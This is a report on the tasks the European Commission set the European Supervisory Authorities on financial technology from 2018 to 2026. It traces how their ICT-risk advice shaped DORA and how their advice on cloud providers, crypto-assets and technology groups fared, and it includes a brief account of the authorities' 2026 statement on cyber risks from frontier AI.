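# What the European Commission Asked of the European Supervisory Authorities on Financial Technology, 2018 to 2026

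## What did the Commission ask the ESAs to do, and were they bound to do it?

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are three European Union (EU) agencies that work towards common rules and supervision in finance. The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banks and payment firms, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurers and workplace pension funds, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers securities markets. In March 2018, and again in September 2020, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a policy document on financial technology and assigned part of the work to the ESAs. The tasks concerned schemes that help innovative firms, computer and cyber risk, the scope of financial law and, from 2020, the use of artificial intelligence (AI). The ESAs came to call these tasks mandates, although in law they were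 requests.

### The authorities and the texts they issue

National supervisors usually license and inspect financial firms, together with the European Central Bank (ECB) for the largest euro area banks. ESMA directly supervises a few firms, including credit rating agencies, but most of the ESAs' work does not involve supervising individual firms. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010), which founded the EBA and has a counterpart for each of the other two authorities, the EBA drafts technical standards, issues guidelines, monitors new financial activities and gives opinions to the EU institutions. Its main decision-making body is a Board of Supervisors, in which the heads of the national supervisors hold the votes.

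Many firms and risks span banking, insurance and securities, so the same law created the Joint Committee to deal with them. It is a forum of the three chairpersons, with the Commission as an observer, and its chair rotates every year. *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010*, in its original wording, listed the committee's main subjects, including financial conglomerates, retail investment products and money laundering. The list was open-ended but did not mention technology.

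The texts this system produces differ in legal force. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, to firms as well as governments. A directive binds each member state to a result but leaves the means to national law, so the rules for firms can vary from country to country. ESA guidelines have less legal force than either. Supervisors and firms must make "every effort" to follow them, and national supervisors have two months after the guidelines are published in all official languages to tell the authority whether they comply, as the EBA explains. A supervisor that declines to comply must give reasons, according to *Guidelines and recommendations issued by European supervisory authorities*, a notice from FIN-FSA, the Finnish supervisor.

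### Two documents, two and a half years apart

The European Commission's *FinTech Action plan* (2018) followed a public consultation in which respondents thought that most innovative business models could operate under existing EU rules. The Commission concluded that the case for broad legislation was "limited" at that stage. It proposed one law the same day, on crowdfunding, and otherwise set out to learn how national supervisors licensed new kinds of firm, what computer security they required, and where their practices diverged. It worried that prescriptive rules introduced too early in a fast-moving market could fail to work as intended, but also that risks such as cyber-attacks could be left unaddressed. The ESAs were an obvious choice for this work because the supervisors whose practices the Commission wanted to compare sat on their boards, and all three authorities had already begun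 mapping the national schemes for innovative firms.

The plan contained six invitations to the ESAs. In three of them, on licensing, national schemes for innovative firms and computer security, the Commission asked for a survey or analysis and then, "where appropriate", guidelines. On licensing and computer security, the ESAs could also advise the Commission to change the law. In the other three, the Commission asked them to help supervisors cooperate on the national schemes, to consider whether guidelines on cloud outsourcing were needed, and to weigh the costs and benefits of a common framework for cyber testing. None of the six was about AI. The Commission mentioned AI as one of several technologies that might raise regulatory questions, but it asked a separate expert group to examine regulatory obstacles, and it made AI a possible topic for a "FinTech Lab" where supervisors could meet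 technology vendors.

The European Commission published its *Digital Finance Strategy for the EU* (2020) on 24 September 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had pushed much of retail finance online. The strategy's four priorities up to 2024 were to remove barriers between national markets for digital services, adapt EU rules so that they did not obstruct innovation, open up financial data, and deal with the risks of the digital shift. On the same day the Commission proposed legislation on computer and cyber risk, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and a set of rules for crypto-assets.

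The ESAs' tasks changed accordingly. In 2018 the Commission had mostly wanted to know whether legislation was needed, but in 2020 it fitted the ESAs' work into a legislative timetable. Guidelines on identity checks were to prepare for technical standards under new anti-money-laundering law, advice on technology companies was to inform amendments due by mid-2022, and guidance on AI was to come after the Commission proposed a general AI law.

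Fontana, in *European supervisory authorities submit their ideas for new Digital Finance Strategy*, reported that each ESA sent its own reply to the Commission's consultation on the planned strategy in June 2020. The EBA asked for high-level principles on AI, EIOPA for a joint framework for data on cyber incidents, and ESMA for harmonised rules that would let innovative firms grow across borders. The Commission attributed the AI task that followed to the consultation as a whole, in which an overwhelming majority of respondents wanted EU guidance on AI in finance, so we can't assume that the task came from the EBA's request.

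### The tasks

The table lists the tasks from both documents. The 2018 deadlines come from the workplan that the European Commission annexed to its plan. An innovation facilitator is either an innovation hub, where firms ask a supervisor how the rules apply to a new product, or a regulatory sandbox, where firms test the product while the supervisor monitors them. The European Forum for Innovation Facilitators (EFIF) links the national facilitators.

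| Task | Set in | Deadline | Addressee | Output | Joint or separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map how supervisors license new business models | 2018 | Q1 2019 | ESAs | A report from each authority, 2019 | Separate |
| Analyse innovation facilitators and identify best practices | 2018 | Q4 2018 | ESAs | Report, January 2019 | Joint |
| Promote cooperation between supervisors on facilitators | 2018 | Q1 2019 | ESAs | EFIF, 2019 | Joint |
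| Explore the need for guidelines on cloud outsourcing | 2018 | Q1 2019 | ESAs | Guidelines from each authority, 2019 to 2021 | Separate |
| Map supervision of ICT (information and communication technology) risk; advise on legislation if necessary | 2018 | Q1 2019 | ESAs | Advice, April 2019 | Joint |
| Weigh the costs and benefits of an EU framework for cyber testing | 2018 | Q4 2018, later Q1 2019 | ESAs | Advice, April 2019 | Joint |
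| Write guidelines on remote customer onboarding | 2020 | Q3 2021 | EBA, in coordination with EIOPA and ESMA | Guidelines, November 2022 | EBA alone |
| Develop a strategy on supervisory data | 2020 | 2021 | The Commission itself, with the ESAs | Commission strategy, December 2021 | Commission document |
| Strengthen EFIF and give it a procedure for cross-border tests | 2020 | Mid-2021 for the procedure | The Commission, with the ESAs and EFIF | Procedure for cross-border tests | Joint, through EFIF |
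| Explore guidance on AI in finance | 2020 | None for the guidance; clarity by 2024 | ESAs and ECB | ESMA statement, 2024; EIOPA opinion, 2025 | Separate |
| Advise on split value chains, platforms and mixed activity groups | 2020, detailed in 2021 | 31 January 2022 | ESAs | Report, January 2022 | Joint |
| Advise on non-bank lending and client funds | 2020 (lending) and 2021 (client funds) | 2021 and 2022 | EBA | EBA advice | EBA alone |

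The three authorities did not always work jointly on invitations addressed to all of them. The Commission invited the ESAs to work on licensing and cloud outsourcing in the same terms as on cyber risk, but each authority dealt with those two subjects in its own sector. The EBA had already issued recommendations on cloud outsourcing for banks in December 2017.

In the last two rows, the Commission itself divided the work. In its call for advice of February 2021, the formal letter that turned the strategy's request into set questions, it asked the ESAs jointly about three subjects and the EBA about two. Sources differ on when the EBA's final report on client funds was due. A&O Shearman's *European Commission calls for advice on digital finance*, a law firm's note on the letter, gives October 2021 for that report and March 2022 for the one on lending, while the ESAs later gave the end of March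 2022 for both.

Customer onboarding means the checks a bank or insurer runs before it takes on a new client. The Commission wanted supervisors to converge on how a firm may identify someone remotely and how far it may rely on checks another firm has already made. The choice of the EBA fits the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2175* (2019), which had given it the anti-money-laundering tasks of all three authorities, with a duty to consult the other two. The EBA issued its guidelines on remote onboarding in November 2022, more than a year after the date in the strategy.

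Supervisory data are the figures that firms must report to their supervisors. The Commission wanted common definitions and machine-readable formats, so that firms could automate their reporting and authorities could combine the data they received. It wrote the strategy itself and published it in December 2021. The ESAs' role in this work had an unusually firm legal basis, because the 2019 reform had made contributing to "a common Union financial data strategy" one of the EBA's statutory tasks.

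### What a mandate amounts to in law

Few of the other tasks had such a specific basis. The Commission "invites" the ESAs throughout the 2018 plan. Its wording varied slightly in 2020, when it was "inviting" the EBA to write the onboarding guidelines, "will invite" the ESAs and the ECB to look into AI, and was "requesting" advice on technology companies. The 2018 and 2020 documents are both communications, which the Commission uses to announce policy and which cannot by themselves impose legal duties on an EU agency. The EBA's founding regulation obliges it to carry out further tasks only if they are set out in the regulation itself or in "other legislative acts".

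In its press release for the sandbox report, *ESAs publish joint report on regulatory sandboxes and innovation hubs* (2019), the EBA used a stronger word than the Commission had, writing that the plan "mandates" the ESAs to carry out the analysis. This usage is common in Brussels and should not be read as an order.

The ESAs therefore needed a legal power to respond, and each output cites one. For the sandbox report they relied on Article 9(4) of their founding regulations, which required each authority to run a committee on financial innovation that brings the national supervisors together and prepares advice for the EU institutions. The report fitted the committee's role, but the article did not require a study of sandboxes or set the end-of-2018 deadline.

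The advice on ICT risk (European Supervisory Authorities, 2019) instead cited Article 34(1), on opinions, and Article 56, on joint positions, as its legal basis. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint European Supervisory Authority response* (2022), the report on technology companies, cited Article 16a(1) and Article 56. The 2019 reform had moved the power to give opinions from Article 34(1) to Article 16a(1). Under Article 16a(1) an authority "may" give an opinion when the Parliament, the Council or the Commission asks for one, or on its own initiative. The ESAs could therefore have declined the requests, and they could have written every one of these reports without being asked.

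Even so, the ESAs were unlikely to decline. Monitoring innovation was already one of their statutory tasks, and since the 2019 reform they have had to take account of technological innovation in everything they do. Much of what the Commission asked for continued work they had already begun. The founding regulations also require the ESAs to act independently and in the interests of the Union as a whole, so they were free to reach their own conclusions on the questions the Commission chose.

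The deadlines, like the requests, were not strict. The sandbox report was due by the end of 2018 and came out on 7 January 2019. The deadline for the study of cyber testing slipped by a quarter, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish Joint Advice on Information and Communication Technology risk management*, and the ESAs delivered the study on 10 April 2019, ten days after the new deadline. They met the deadline for the 2022 report, which they sent on 31 January and published a week later, according to the EBA's *The ESAs recommend actions to ensure the EU’s regulatory and supervisory framework* (2022).

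The Commission addressed the ESAs, which chose to respond through the Joint Committee because, as they explained in the 2019 advice, many aspects of ICT risk and cybersecurity cut across sectors. The committee could help the three authorities agree on a common text, but the legal power to give an opinion belonged to each authority, whose Board of Supervisors adopts its opinions. Joint advice was thus three opinions with the same wording, one adopted by each board. The first page of text in the 2019 advice sets out the separate competences of the EBA, EIOPA and ESMA to deliver it. The 2022 covering letter, available in the Council of the EU's *Response from the European Supervisory Authorities* (2022), also bears the names of all three chairs.

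A request from the Commission was enough for the ESAs to carry out a study, but not to run a scheme. When they recommended a common framework for testing firms' cyber defences, they said they would need a legal basis and an explicit mandate to develop and implement it, by which they meant legislation.

The advice did not bind the Commission either. In almost every field, only the Commission can propose an EU law, and the Parliament and the Council then decide on it, so the ESAs' recommendations had legal effect only if those institutions took them up. The Commission did take up the advice on ICT risk. The explanatory text of its DORA proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces, presents the proposal partly as a response to the ESAs' 2019 advice.

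## How did the ESAs' advice on ICT risk become EU law?

On 10 April 2019 the ESAs answered the Commission's two requests on ICT risk with two pieces of joint advice. In one they recommended changes to financial law, and in the other they considered whether to create a common EU framework for testing firms' cyber defences. The Commission drew on both when it prepared DORA, which contains most of what the ESAs asked for, but in a different legal form. The Commission went further on cyber testing than the ESAs had advised.

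### What the ESAs found and proposed

EU financial law in 2019 mostly treated ICT risk as a kind of operational risk, meaning the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The European Supervisory Authorities reviewed the laws for each sector and found that they typically did not mention ICT explicitly. The main banking directive required contingency plans but had no specific ICT duties. The payment services directive required security measures, so a bank had explicit security duties under EU law when it handled payments, but not when it took deposits or made loans. In securities markets, the law on central securities depositories, which settle trades, expressly covered faults in information systems, while the law on credit rating agencies had no specific provision on operational risk.

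National rules filled some of the gaps. EIOPA surveyed insurance supervisors, and 22 of the 28 countries that replied had written their own rules on ICT security. EIOPA found these rules quite similar. Supervision varied more, from no specific supervision in some countries to on-site inspections in others.

The ESAs did not ask for a single new law. Each proposed changes for its own sector:

- The EBA wanted new articles on operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep services running through a disruption, in the banking and payments directives.
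- ESMA wanted references to cybersecurity, in consistent terms, in the laws that lacked them, and incident reporting duties for firms that had none.
- EIOPA considered existing insurance law a sound base and planned to write guidelines, but thought that insurers should have an article on resilience if banks got one.

The ESAs also made two joint proposals. The first was to simplify incident reporting, because a firm might have to report one incident to several authorities, with different forms and deadlines. The ESAs wanted common templates and terms and, where possible, common deadlines. But they thought each reporting scheme served its own purpose, and concluded that "no incident reporting requirements should be removed".

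The other joint proposal concerned suppliers. A few large companies provided cloud computing to most of the EU financial sector, so a serious failure at one could disrupt many firms at once. The ESAs asked the Commission to consider a law that would define which providers were critical, set the extent of oversight and name the authority responsible. They did not propose supervising these providers as fully as banks. They cited central banks' existing oversight of Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, as an example.

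Lorraine Johnston, a lawyer at Ashurst, welcomed much of the advice but saw one "glaring" omission, the lack of recommendations on how boards should govern ICT risk, according to Finextra's *European regulators advise against one-size-fits-all cybersecurity policy*. Her criticism was slightly harsh, since the EBA's proposed articles were about governance and internal controls, but the ESAs had not said what a board itself must do.

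### Testing firms with simulated attacks

The second piece of advice was about threat-led penetration testing, in which specialists attack a firm's live systems in a controlled way, using the methods of real attackers. As the European Supervisory Authorities described it, a specialist company first studies who is likely to attack the firm and how, and the firm and its testers use the findings to choose realistic scenarios and targets. An independent "red team" then tries to reach the targets, while the firm's defenders, the "blue team", have little or no warning. A small "white team" inside the firm knows about the test and can stop it if it endangers live services. Afterwards the red and blue teams compare what the attackers did with what the defenders noticed, and the firm plans its repairs.

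In May 2018 the ECB published TIBER-EU, a common method for these tests that it had developed with the national central banks. Authorities can choose whether to adopt it, and firms do not pass or fail. TIBER-EU grew out of a Dutch scheme from 2016, which was built on a British one from 2014. The roughly 30 institutions in the Dutch scheme paid a third of the costs of the central bank's team and agreed in 2018 to continue for another three years, which suggests that they found the tests worthwhile. But they complained that the market for highly qualified testers was small and that quality depended heavily on the individuals involved. They also thought a firm should be tested at most once every two or three years.

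There was little evidence on costs. The EBA surveyed selected banks and banking federations in early 2019 and received ten replies, only four of them from respondents that had taken part in a test. Estimates of the staff a firm needed for one test ranged from 1 to 50 full-time posts. In the three cases where respondents could separate out the total cost, it was 0.1% to 0.3% of the ICT budget. Respondents also feared duplication. Without a common framework, two of them could face up to two tests a year and another could face three. The Dutch experience suggested that authorities would need a team of three or four people to test 15 institutions, and eight or nine to test 30.

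The ESAs acknowledged that the survey was not representative. They still concluded that the benefits of a common framework would outweigh its costs, especially if supervisors in different countries accepted each other's results.

Even so, the ESAs called it premature to pursue a specific framework, because firms differed too much in what they called cyber maturity. Insurers, for example, had less detailed rules than banks and varied more in size. A firm that has not fixed its known weaknesses learns little from an expensive simulated attack that only confirms them. Practical questions were also unresolved, including which firms counted as significant and who would be liable if a test caused damage. The ESAs therefore proposed to begin with basic security for all firms and a voluntary EU framework for advanced tests. Once enough firms were ready, the ESAs or other authorities could coordinate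 tests of the most critical ones.

### From advice to legislation

The table compares the ESAs' main proposals with DORA as the Commission proposed it and as the Parliament and the Council adopted it.

| Subject | ESAs, April 2019 | Commission, September 2020 | Adopted text, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT risk management | Amend the laws of each sector | One regulation for most kinds of financial firm | One regulation, without statutory auditors |
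| Incident reporting | Align forms and terms; remove no duty | One scheme for major incidents; delete overlapping duties | One scheme for major incidents |
| Threat-led testing | Voluntary at first | Compulsory for significant, cyber-mature firms | Compulsory for selected firms, normally at least every three years |
| Critical providers | Oversight short of full supervision | Oversight led by one of the ESAs | Oversight led by one of the ESAs |

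The Commission's documents provide good evidence that the advice influenced the proposal. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) describes the rules on ICT risk management as "in line with the joint ESAs technical advice". Commission staff used almost the same words about incident reporting, testing and the oversight of providers in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020). They also considered making firms hold more capital against ICT losses, and noted as a drawback that the ESAs had recommended a different kind of measure.

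The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, examined a draft in May 2020. It objected that the Commission's staff had not adequately accounted for the ESAs' advice or explained why their preferred option deviated from it. The staff revised the assessment in response, but it still overstated their agreement with the ESAs in places. The ESAs had wanted to keep every existing duty to report incidents, whereas the Commission planned to delete overlapping ones so that a firm would report a major incident once, to one financial supervisor. Both wanted to reserve advanced tests for significant firms, but the ESAs had advised making them voluntary at first.

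The staff also repeated the ESAs' estimate that a test costs 0.1% to 0.3% of a firm's ICT budget, without mentioning that it came from three cases. They based their own calculation on replies to a public consultation, which put the cost of a test at €250,000 to €500,000. They expected about 100 firms to face tests for the first time, at a total cost of €25 million to €50 million. The figure of 100 was a guess, based on the assumptions that 1% of some 21,000 financial firms were significant and that half of those already underwent tests.

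The Commission moved faster than the ESAs advised because member states were setting up their own testing schemes. Its staff estimated that a bank active in several countries could face between two and five similar tests. Common rules would let supervisors recognise one test across the EU, which the staff thought could save 44 cross-border banking groups between €11 million and €88 million in total. The Commission reflected the ESAs' concern about maturity by having supervisors require the tests only of firms that were both significant and cyber mature. The ESAs' longer-term idea of coordinating tests themselves was part of a more ambitious option, which also included a new authority to supervise technology providers. The Commission's staff rejected that option, mainly because of its cost.

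The Commission also chose a single regulation because many of the existing rules were in directives, and national versions had diverged. It also used the regulation to address the gap Johnston had pointed out, by making a firm's management body fully responsible for managing ICT risk.

The ESAs were one of several influences on DORA. The main contributors named by the European Commission also included the ECB, the national supervisors, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the whole financial system. TIBER-EU offered a model for testing, and the rules on risk management drew on international standards. Respondents to the public consultation broadly supported a dedicated framework. Much of DORA might therefore have looked similar without the ESAs' advice. Their influence is easiest to see in the oversight of critical providers,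 for which the EU had no general system. The European Commission cited their 2019 proposal when it set out the problem, and used an EBA note from March 2020 to describe how American agencies examine banks' technology suppliers.

The Parliament and the Council adopted DORA as Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 in December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. They kept the main structure of the Commission's proposal but left out statutory auditors and changed the rule on providers from outside the EU. The Commission had wanted to stop financial firms from using a critical provider with no establishment in the EU. Under the adopted text, such a provider has 12 months after its designation to set up an EU subsidiary.

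### A bank and its cloud provider

Suppose, for example, that a bank runs its mobile app and stores its customer records on a large cloud company's servers. Before DORA, the detailed rules on this arrangement came mostly from guidelines. The Commission's 2018 task on cloud outsourcing had led to three sets of guidelines. The EBA's, issued in 2019, covered outsourcing generally, EIOPA's covered insurers' use of the cloud, and ESMA's, issued in 2021, were for securities markets. The EBA's guidelines required the bank to keep a register of its outsourcing contracts, but the European Commission noted that some national supervisors did not follow the guidelines in full.

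A bank remained responsible for whatever it outsourced, but it often had little power over the provider. Its contract might not give it adequate rights to inspect the provider's work or learn which subcontractors handled its data. The bank's supervisor had even less power, because supervisors generally had to act through the bank. If an outage stopped payments and exposed customer data, the bank could have to file one report within four hours under payments law and another within 72 hours under data protection law. It might also have to notify the ECB and its country's cybersecurity authority.

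Under DORA, the contract must state where the provider processes data and what level of service it guarantees, and must give the bank rights of access, audit and termination. The bank reports a major ICT incident to its financial supervisor, which passes the details on to other authorities. A breach of personal data still requires a separate notification under data protection law.

If the ESAs have designated the cloud provider as critical, one of them acts as its Lead Overseer. The Lead Overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and issue non-binding recommendations, but it does not license the provider. The provider pays fees for the oversight. If the provider does not address a serious risk, the bank's supervisor can, as a last resort, require the bank to suspend its use of the service. The bank remains responsible for managing its own risk, as the ESAs recommended in 2019.

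### DORA in operation

The ESAs designated the first 19 critical providers in November 2025, including EU subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that risk managers questioned how far the list reached into the United States, and supervisors' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The Commission's staff had already warned in 2020 that oversight might not remove concentration risk in a market dominated by four large non-European companies. A Lead Overseer can press a provider to become more reliable, but this does not give banks more providers to choose from.

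The first annual report on incidents under DORA, from June 2026, suggests that the ESAs were right to look beyond financial firms. Third parties caused a third of ICT failures, according to Walker (2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). However, a count of failures does not measure how much harm each one did.

The Commission returned to the problem of duplicate reports in November 2025. In its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, it proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, where firms could file the incident reports required by DORA, data protection law and other EU laws. In one respect this proposal is closer to the ESAs' original advice than DORA was, because it would combine the filing but keep most of the separate reporting duties.

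DORA covers ICT services, but banks also buy many other services from outside companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), the EBA published final guidelines on the risks of these non-ICT services on 18 September 2026. The new guidelines replace the EBA's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing and extend beyond outsourcing.

### The 2026 statement on frontier AI

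On 31 July 2026 the ESAs issued *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, a statement on the risks from frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They had not discussed these risks in 2019. The ESAs warned that such models can quickly find and exploit weaknesses in software, including in systems that many firms share. The models can also help defenders, but defenders have to check their fixes before applying them, which can give attackers an advantage. The ESRB had issued a warning about the same danger in June, and the Commission had published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July. The ESAs issued the statement under their general mandate to promote coordination between supervisors, not in reply to the tasks of 2018 or 2020.

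The ESAs encouraged firms to adapt the controls they already have. Firms should know what systems they run and which are critical, repair weaknesses sooner, and watch for intrusions continuously instead of at set intervals. They should also protect their backups and prepare for several systems failing at once. The ESAs expected boards to provide enough money, assign clear responsibilities and reconsider how much risk they are willing to accept. Each firm should take measures in proportion to its size, risks and the complexity of its business.

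The binding duties are still those in DORA and, for companies that develop the most powerful models, the AI Act. The statement's annex gives examples of protective measures, but the ESAs say it "does not establish additional requirements". In firmer parts of the main text, they say that firms should set up suitable governance "without delay" and that supervisors should make sure boards are fully committed. A bank does not break the law merely by departing from the statement, but its supervisor may well consider the statement when judging whether the bank complies with DORA.

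The ESAs have a more direct role than in 2019 because they now oversee the critical providers. Before publishing the statement, they began asking relevant providers how they were managing the new risks, and they used the answers to set priorities for their 2027 oversight plan. They have started adding AI-related risks to their method for examining providers and expect their 2027 examinations to assess how prepared the providers are.

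## Did the advice on technology companies change the reach of financial regulation?

Under DORA the ESAs oversee technology companies as suppliers to financial firms. The Commission also asked them about technology companies that offer financial services themselves, or own firms that do. The ESAs' advice had mixed results. EU law now covers most crypto-asset businesses, and it has extended anti-money-laundering duties to crowdfunding platforms and deposit protection to client money that payment firms hold. But the ESAs' most ambitious idea, supervising a technology group as a whole once its financial business becomes large enough, did not become law.

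### Licensing and crypto-assets

The regulatory perimeter separates the activities and firms that financial law covers from those it does not. In 2018 the Commission asked the authorities to map how supervisors license new business models, partly to learn whether the perimeter was in the right place. Each authority reported on its own sector in 2019, and none found a need for a special "fintech" licence. EIOPA collected good licensing practices that fitted existing insurance law. ESMA found that most innovative firms could work under existing securities rules, with crypto-assets and crowdfunding as the main gaps. The EBA found that EU payments law had recently brought many firms inside the perimeter, and that most of those still outside offered ancillary or non-financial services.

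In its 2018 plan, the Commission said it would monitor crypto-assets with the ESAs and others and then decide whether the EU should act, but it made no separate invitation on the subject. The EBA and ESMA each published advice in January 2019. Some crypto-assets already fell under EU law because they worked like securities or electronic money, but most fell outside it, so their buyers had little protection. ESMA added that the rules were hard to apply even to tokens that counted as securities.

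The Commission cited this advice when it proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020. MiCA has applied in full since 30 December 2024 and requires companies that issue, trade or hold many kinds of crypto-asset to be authorised. The advice was one cause of the proposal, but the Commission might well have legislated without it, because Facebook's 2019 plan for a global digital currency had alarmed governments.

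### The call for advice of February 2021

In its 2020 strategy, the European Commission adopted the principle "same activity, same risk, same rules". For example, a technology company that lends to consumers should give them the same information as a bank does. But a bank also takes deposits, so its capital rules should not necessarily apply to the technology company. The Commission also wanted regulation to be proportionate and to pay particular attention to significant operators, which implies that a very large company may pose more risk than a small one doing the same thing.

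In its call for advice of 2 February 2021, the Commission asked the ESAs for joint advice on three subjects. One was fragmented value chains, in which several companies carry out the steps of a service that a single bank or insurer used to provide. Another was digital platforms that offer or bundle products from several providers. The last was mixed activity groups, which combine financial and non-financial business. An interim report was due on 31 October 2021, three months before the final one.

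The EBA alone had to advise on non-bank lending and the protection of client funds. The EBA (2021) confirmed in an opinion that its final report on client funds was due on 31 October 2021, so the later date in the ESAs' joint report appears to be wrong.

### What the ESAs found

The European Supervisory Authorities drew on earlier studies, surveys of national supervisors and public consultations. ESMA received survey answers from 28 national supervisors and 32 responses to a call for evidence, and more than 500 people attended a joint online workshop in September 2021. The supervisors answered on a "best-effort" basis because they often could not see what happened on platforms or in mixed groups outside their remit. The vast majority had limited visibility of how far financial firms relied on platforms, so the survey was better evidence of what supervisors could not see than of the size of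 the market.

Other figures came from market research and international bodies. Some services were already highly concentrated. Platforms that distribute investment funds in the EU administered €2.8 trillion of assets at the end of 2020, and one of them had 61% of the market. A trading platform reported 20 million users and was open to investors in all 27 member states.

Large technology companies, or BigTechs, were less prominent in EU finance. Financial services made up about 11% of revenue across a worldwide sample of them, and only eight were known to have subsidiaries carrying out regulated financial services in the EU. The ESAs suggested that strict regulation, thin margins, strong competition and consumers' trust in existing banks had kept BigTechs away. But they could grow quickly because they already had customers, data and money. In India, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe together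 handled over 79% of transactions on the national instant-payment network. The case for new EU rules was therefore based mainly on what might happen in the future.

The ESAs cited the case of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed after announcing in June 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing. Wirecard processed payments for 250,000 merchants and owned a licensed German bank, but in many countries it relied on outside partners, the largest of them in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. The ESAs concluded that supervisors had lacked a clear view of the group's business model and its activities outside the EU. Under the rules at the time, how much of a group supervisors covered could depend on the regulated firm's place in it, and Wirecard's bank was a subsidiary. However, the allegations against Wirecard included false accounting, which broader group supervision would not necessarily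 have exposed.

### The recommendations

The report contained ten recommendations for all sectors and two for insurance. The four that most directly concern the reach of regulation cover suppliers, cross-border services, mixed groups and cooperation between authorities.

Recommendation 1 was about dependence on outside companies. The ESAs welcomed DORA but noted that it covered only ICT risk. They asked the Commission to assess the other risks of this dependence and, once DORA applied, to check whether it missed any important providers. One possible gap was the companies that report derivatives trades to the authorities for other firms. These companies were largely unsupervised, although ESMA traced many errors in the data to them. EIOPA also wanted general outsourcing rules added to the insurance distribution directive, which had none.

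In Recommendation 4, the ESAs asked the Commission for guidance, covering all sectors, on when a digital service counts as provided in another member state. A firm licensed in one EU country can serve the others, either through a branch or directly across the border, but it must usually notify its supervisor first. If a customer in Spain opens an account through a Lithuanian firm's app, it may be unclear whether the firm is active in Spain, and so which supervisor handles a complaint. EIOPA's working answer for insurance brokers was that a general website in the broker's home language does not count as cross-border business if it neither targets foreign customers nor lets them buy. In an earlier report, which they quoted, the ESAs had gone further and said that legislators should clarify the matter because the ESAs' own guidelines could not.

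Recommendation 7, on mixed activity groups, had three parts:

- The Commission should update the definitions that decide which companies belong to a supervised banking or insurance group, so that essential digital subsidiaries count.
- It should have the ESAs examine whether technology groups need new rules on prudential consolidation, which means applying requirements such as capital to a group as if it were one company.
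- It should have them consider a separate framework for supervising the whole group, which would apply once its financial business reached a critical level.

The EU wrote the Financial Conglomerates Directive (FICOD) in 2002 for groups that combine banking and insurance. A group usually qualifies only if financial companies hold more than 40% of its assets. The ESAs advised against extending FICOD to technology companies, because that would complicate a law that worked well. They saw it as a model for a new law.

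Recommendation 8 was about cooperation between financial supervisors and the authorities for competition, data protection, consumer protection and cybersecurity. The ESAs offered three models that could be combined: a voluntary committee without decision-making powers, dedicated staff in each EU authority, and supervisory colleges for particular groups or platforms. A college is a standing group of the authorities that supervise parts of the same company. Secrecy and data protection rules could hinder all three models.

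In their remaining recommendations, the ESAs sought to protect consumers through clearer on-screen information, safeguards against unsuitable bundles and a named contact for complaints when several firms provide one service. They also called for better financial education, more expertise among supervisors and anti-money-laundering rules for crowdfunding. They undertook to improve cooperation between home and host supervisors and to monitor financial advice on social media. EIOPA planned to study which side businesses insurers may run, and saw no pressing need for special rules on peer-to-peer insurance.

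### A platform with three financial subsidiaries

Suppose an online marketplace with €50 billion in assets owns a payment firm, a consumer lender and an insurance broker, which together hold €4 billion. The payment firm's supervisor checks that it has enough capital and keeps customers' money separate from its own. The lender may need a licence, depending on the country. The broker's supervisor looks mainly at how it sells policies. The three subsidiaries may be in different countries.

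All three depend on the marketplace for customers, data and software. The parent also finances the lender, which uses the payment firm's records to choose its borrowers. If the parent runs into trouble, the lender could lose its funding, the payment firm its systems and the broker its customers, all at the same time. Each supervisor might know about its own firm's dependence on the parent, but none is responsible for the combined risk.

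Existing group rules would not cover this group. It has no bank or insurer, so the consolidation rules for banking and insurance groups do not apply. It also does not meet FICOD's tests, because a broker is not an insurer and financial companies hold only 8% of the group's assets.

Under the framework the ESAs had in mind, the parent might have to report large transactions between group companies, show that it manages risks properly and hold enough capital for its financial business. Supervisors could also require it to place the three firms under one holding company. This would let them examine the firms' shared risks in one place without having to regulate the group's shoe sales.

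### Objections from both sides

The exchanges' federation FESE (2021) told ESMA that the whole digital finance package should follow the principle of "same business, same risk, same rules". Exchanges had an interest in this because they already bore the cost of regulation. The ESAs largely agreed that similar activities should face similar standards, whatever technology a firm uses.

ESMA's stakeholder group, which represents industry, consumers and others, was more worried about the size of technology companies. In *Advice to ESMA* (2021), it warned that digitalisation had often led to highly concentrated markets, and called for safeguards against platforms' market power. Applying the same rules to every company that carries out the same activity would not solve that problem. The ESAs responded mainly by proposing closer cooperation with competition authorities. The Commission had already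 proposed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law meant to deal with the largest platforms, in December 2020.

The ESAs also raised objections to their own ideas, acknowledging that banking rules do not always suit other firms, as experience with investment firms had shown. EIOPA thought that full insurance group supervision of technology companies would be disproportionate, partly because one technology company might serve many competing insurers. The ESAs therefore recommended that the Commission ask them for further analysis before deciding on consolidation, which was sensible but left the Commission with no draft rule to adopt.

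### What followed

The Commission had promised to decide on legislative changes by mid-2022. Changes came through several laws rather than one package for technology companies, and the Commission had proposed some of them before the ESAs reported. The table shows what happened to the recommendations addressed to the Commission.

| Recommendation | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Address non-ICT dependence on outside firms | EBA guidelines for its sector, September 2026 | Partly adopted |
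| 2. Update disclosure, sales and complaints rules | New rules on distance contracts, 2023 | Partly adopted |
| 3. Improve financial and digital literacy | Commission strategy on financial literacy, 2025 | Partly adopted |
| 4. Clarify when digital services are cross-border | Proposals on reporting and supervision, but no common test | Unclear |
| 5. Strengthen supervisors' skills | EU training academy, already planned | Adopted |
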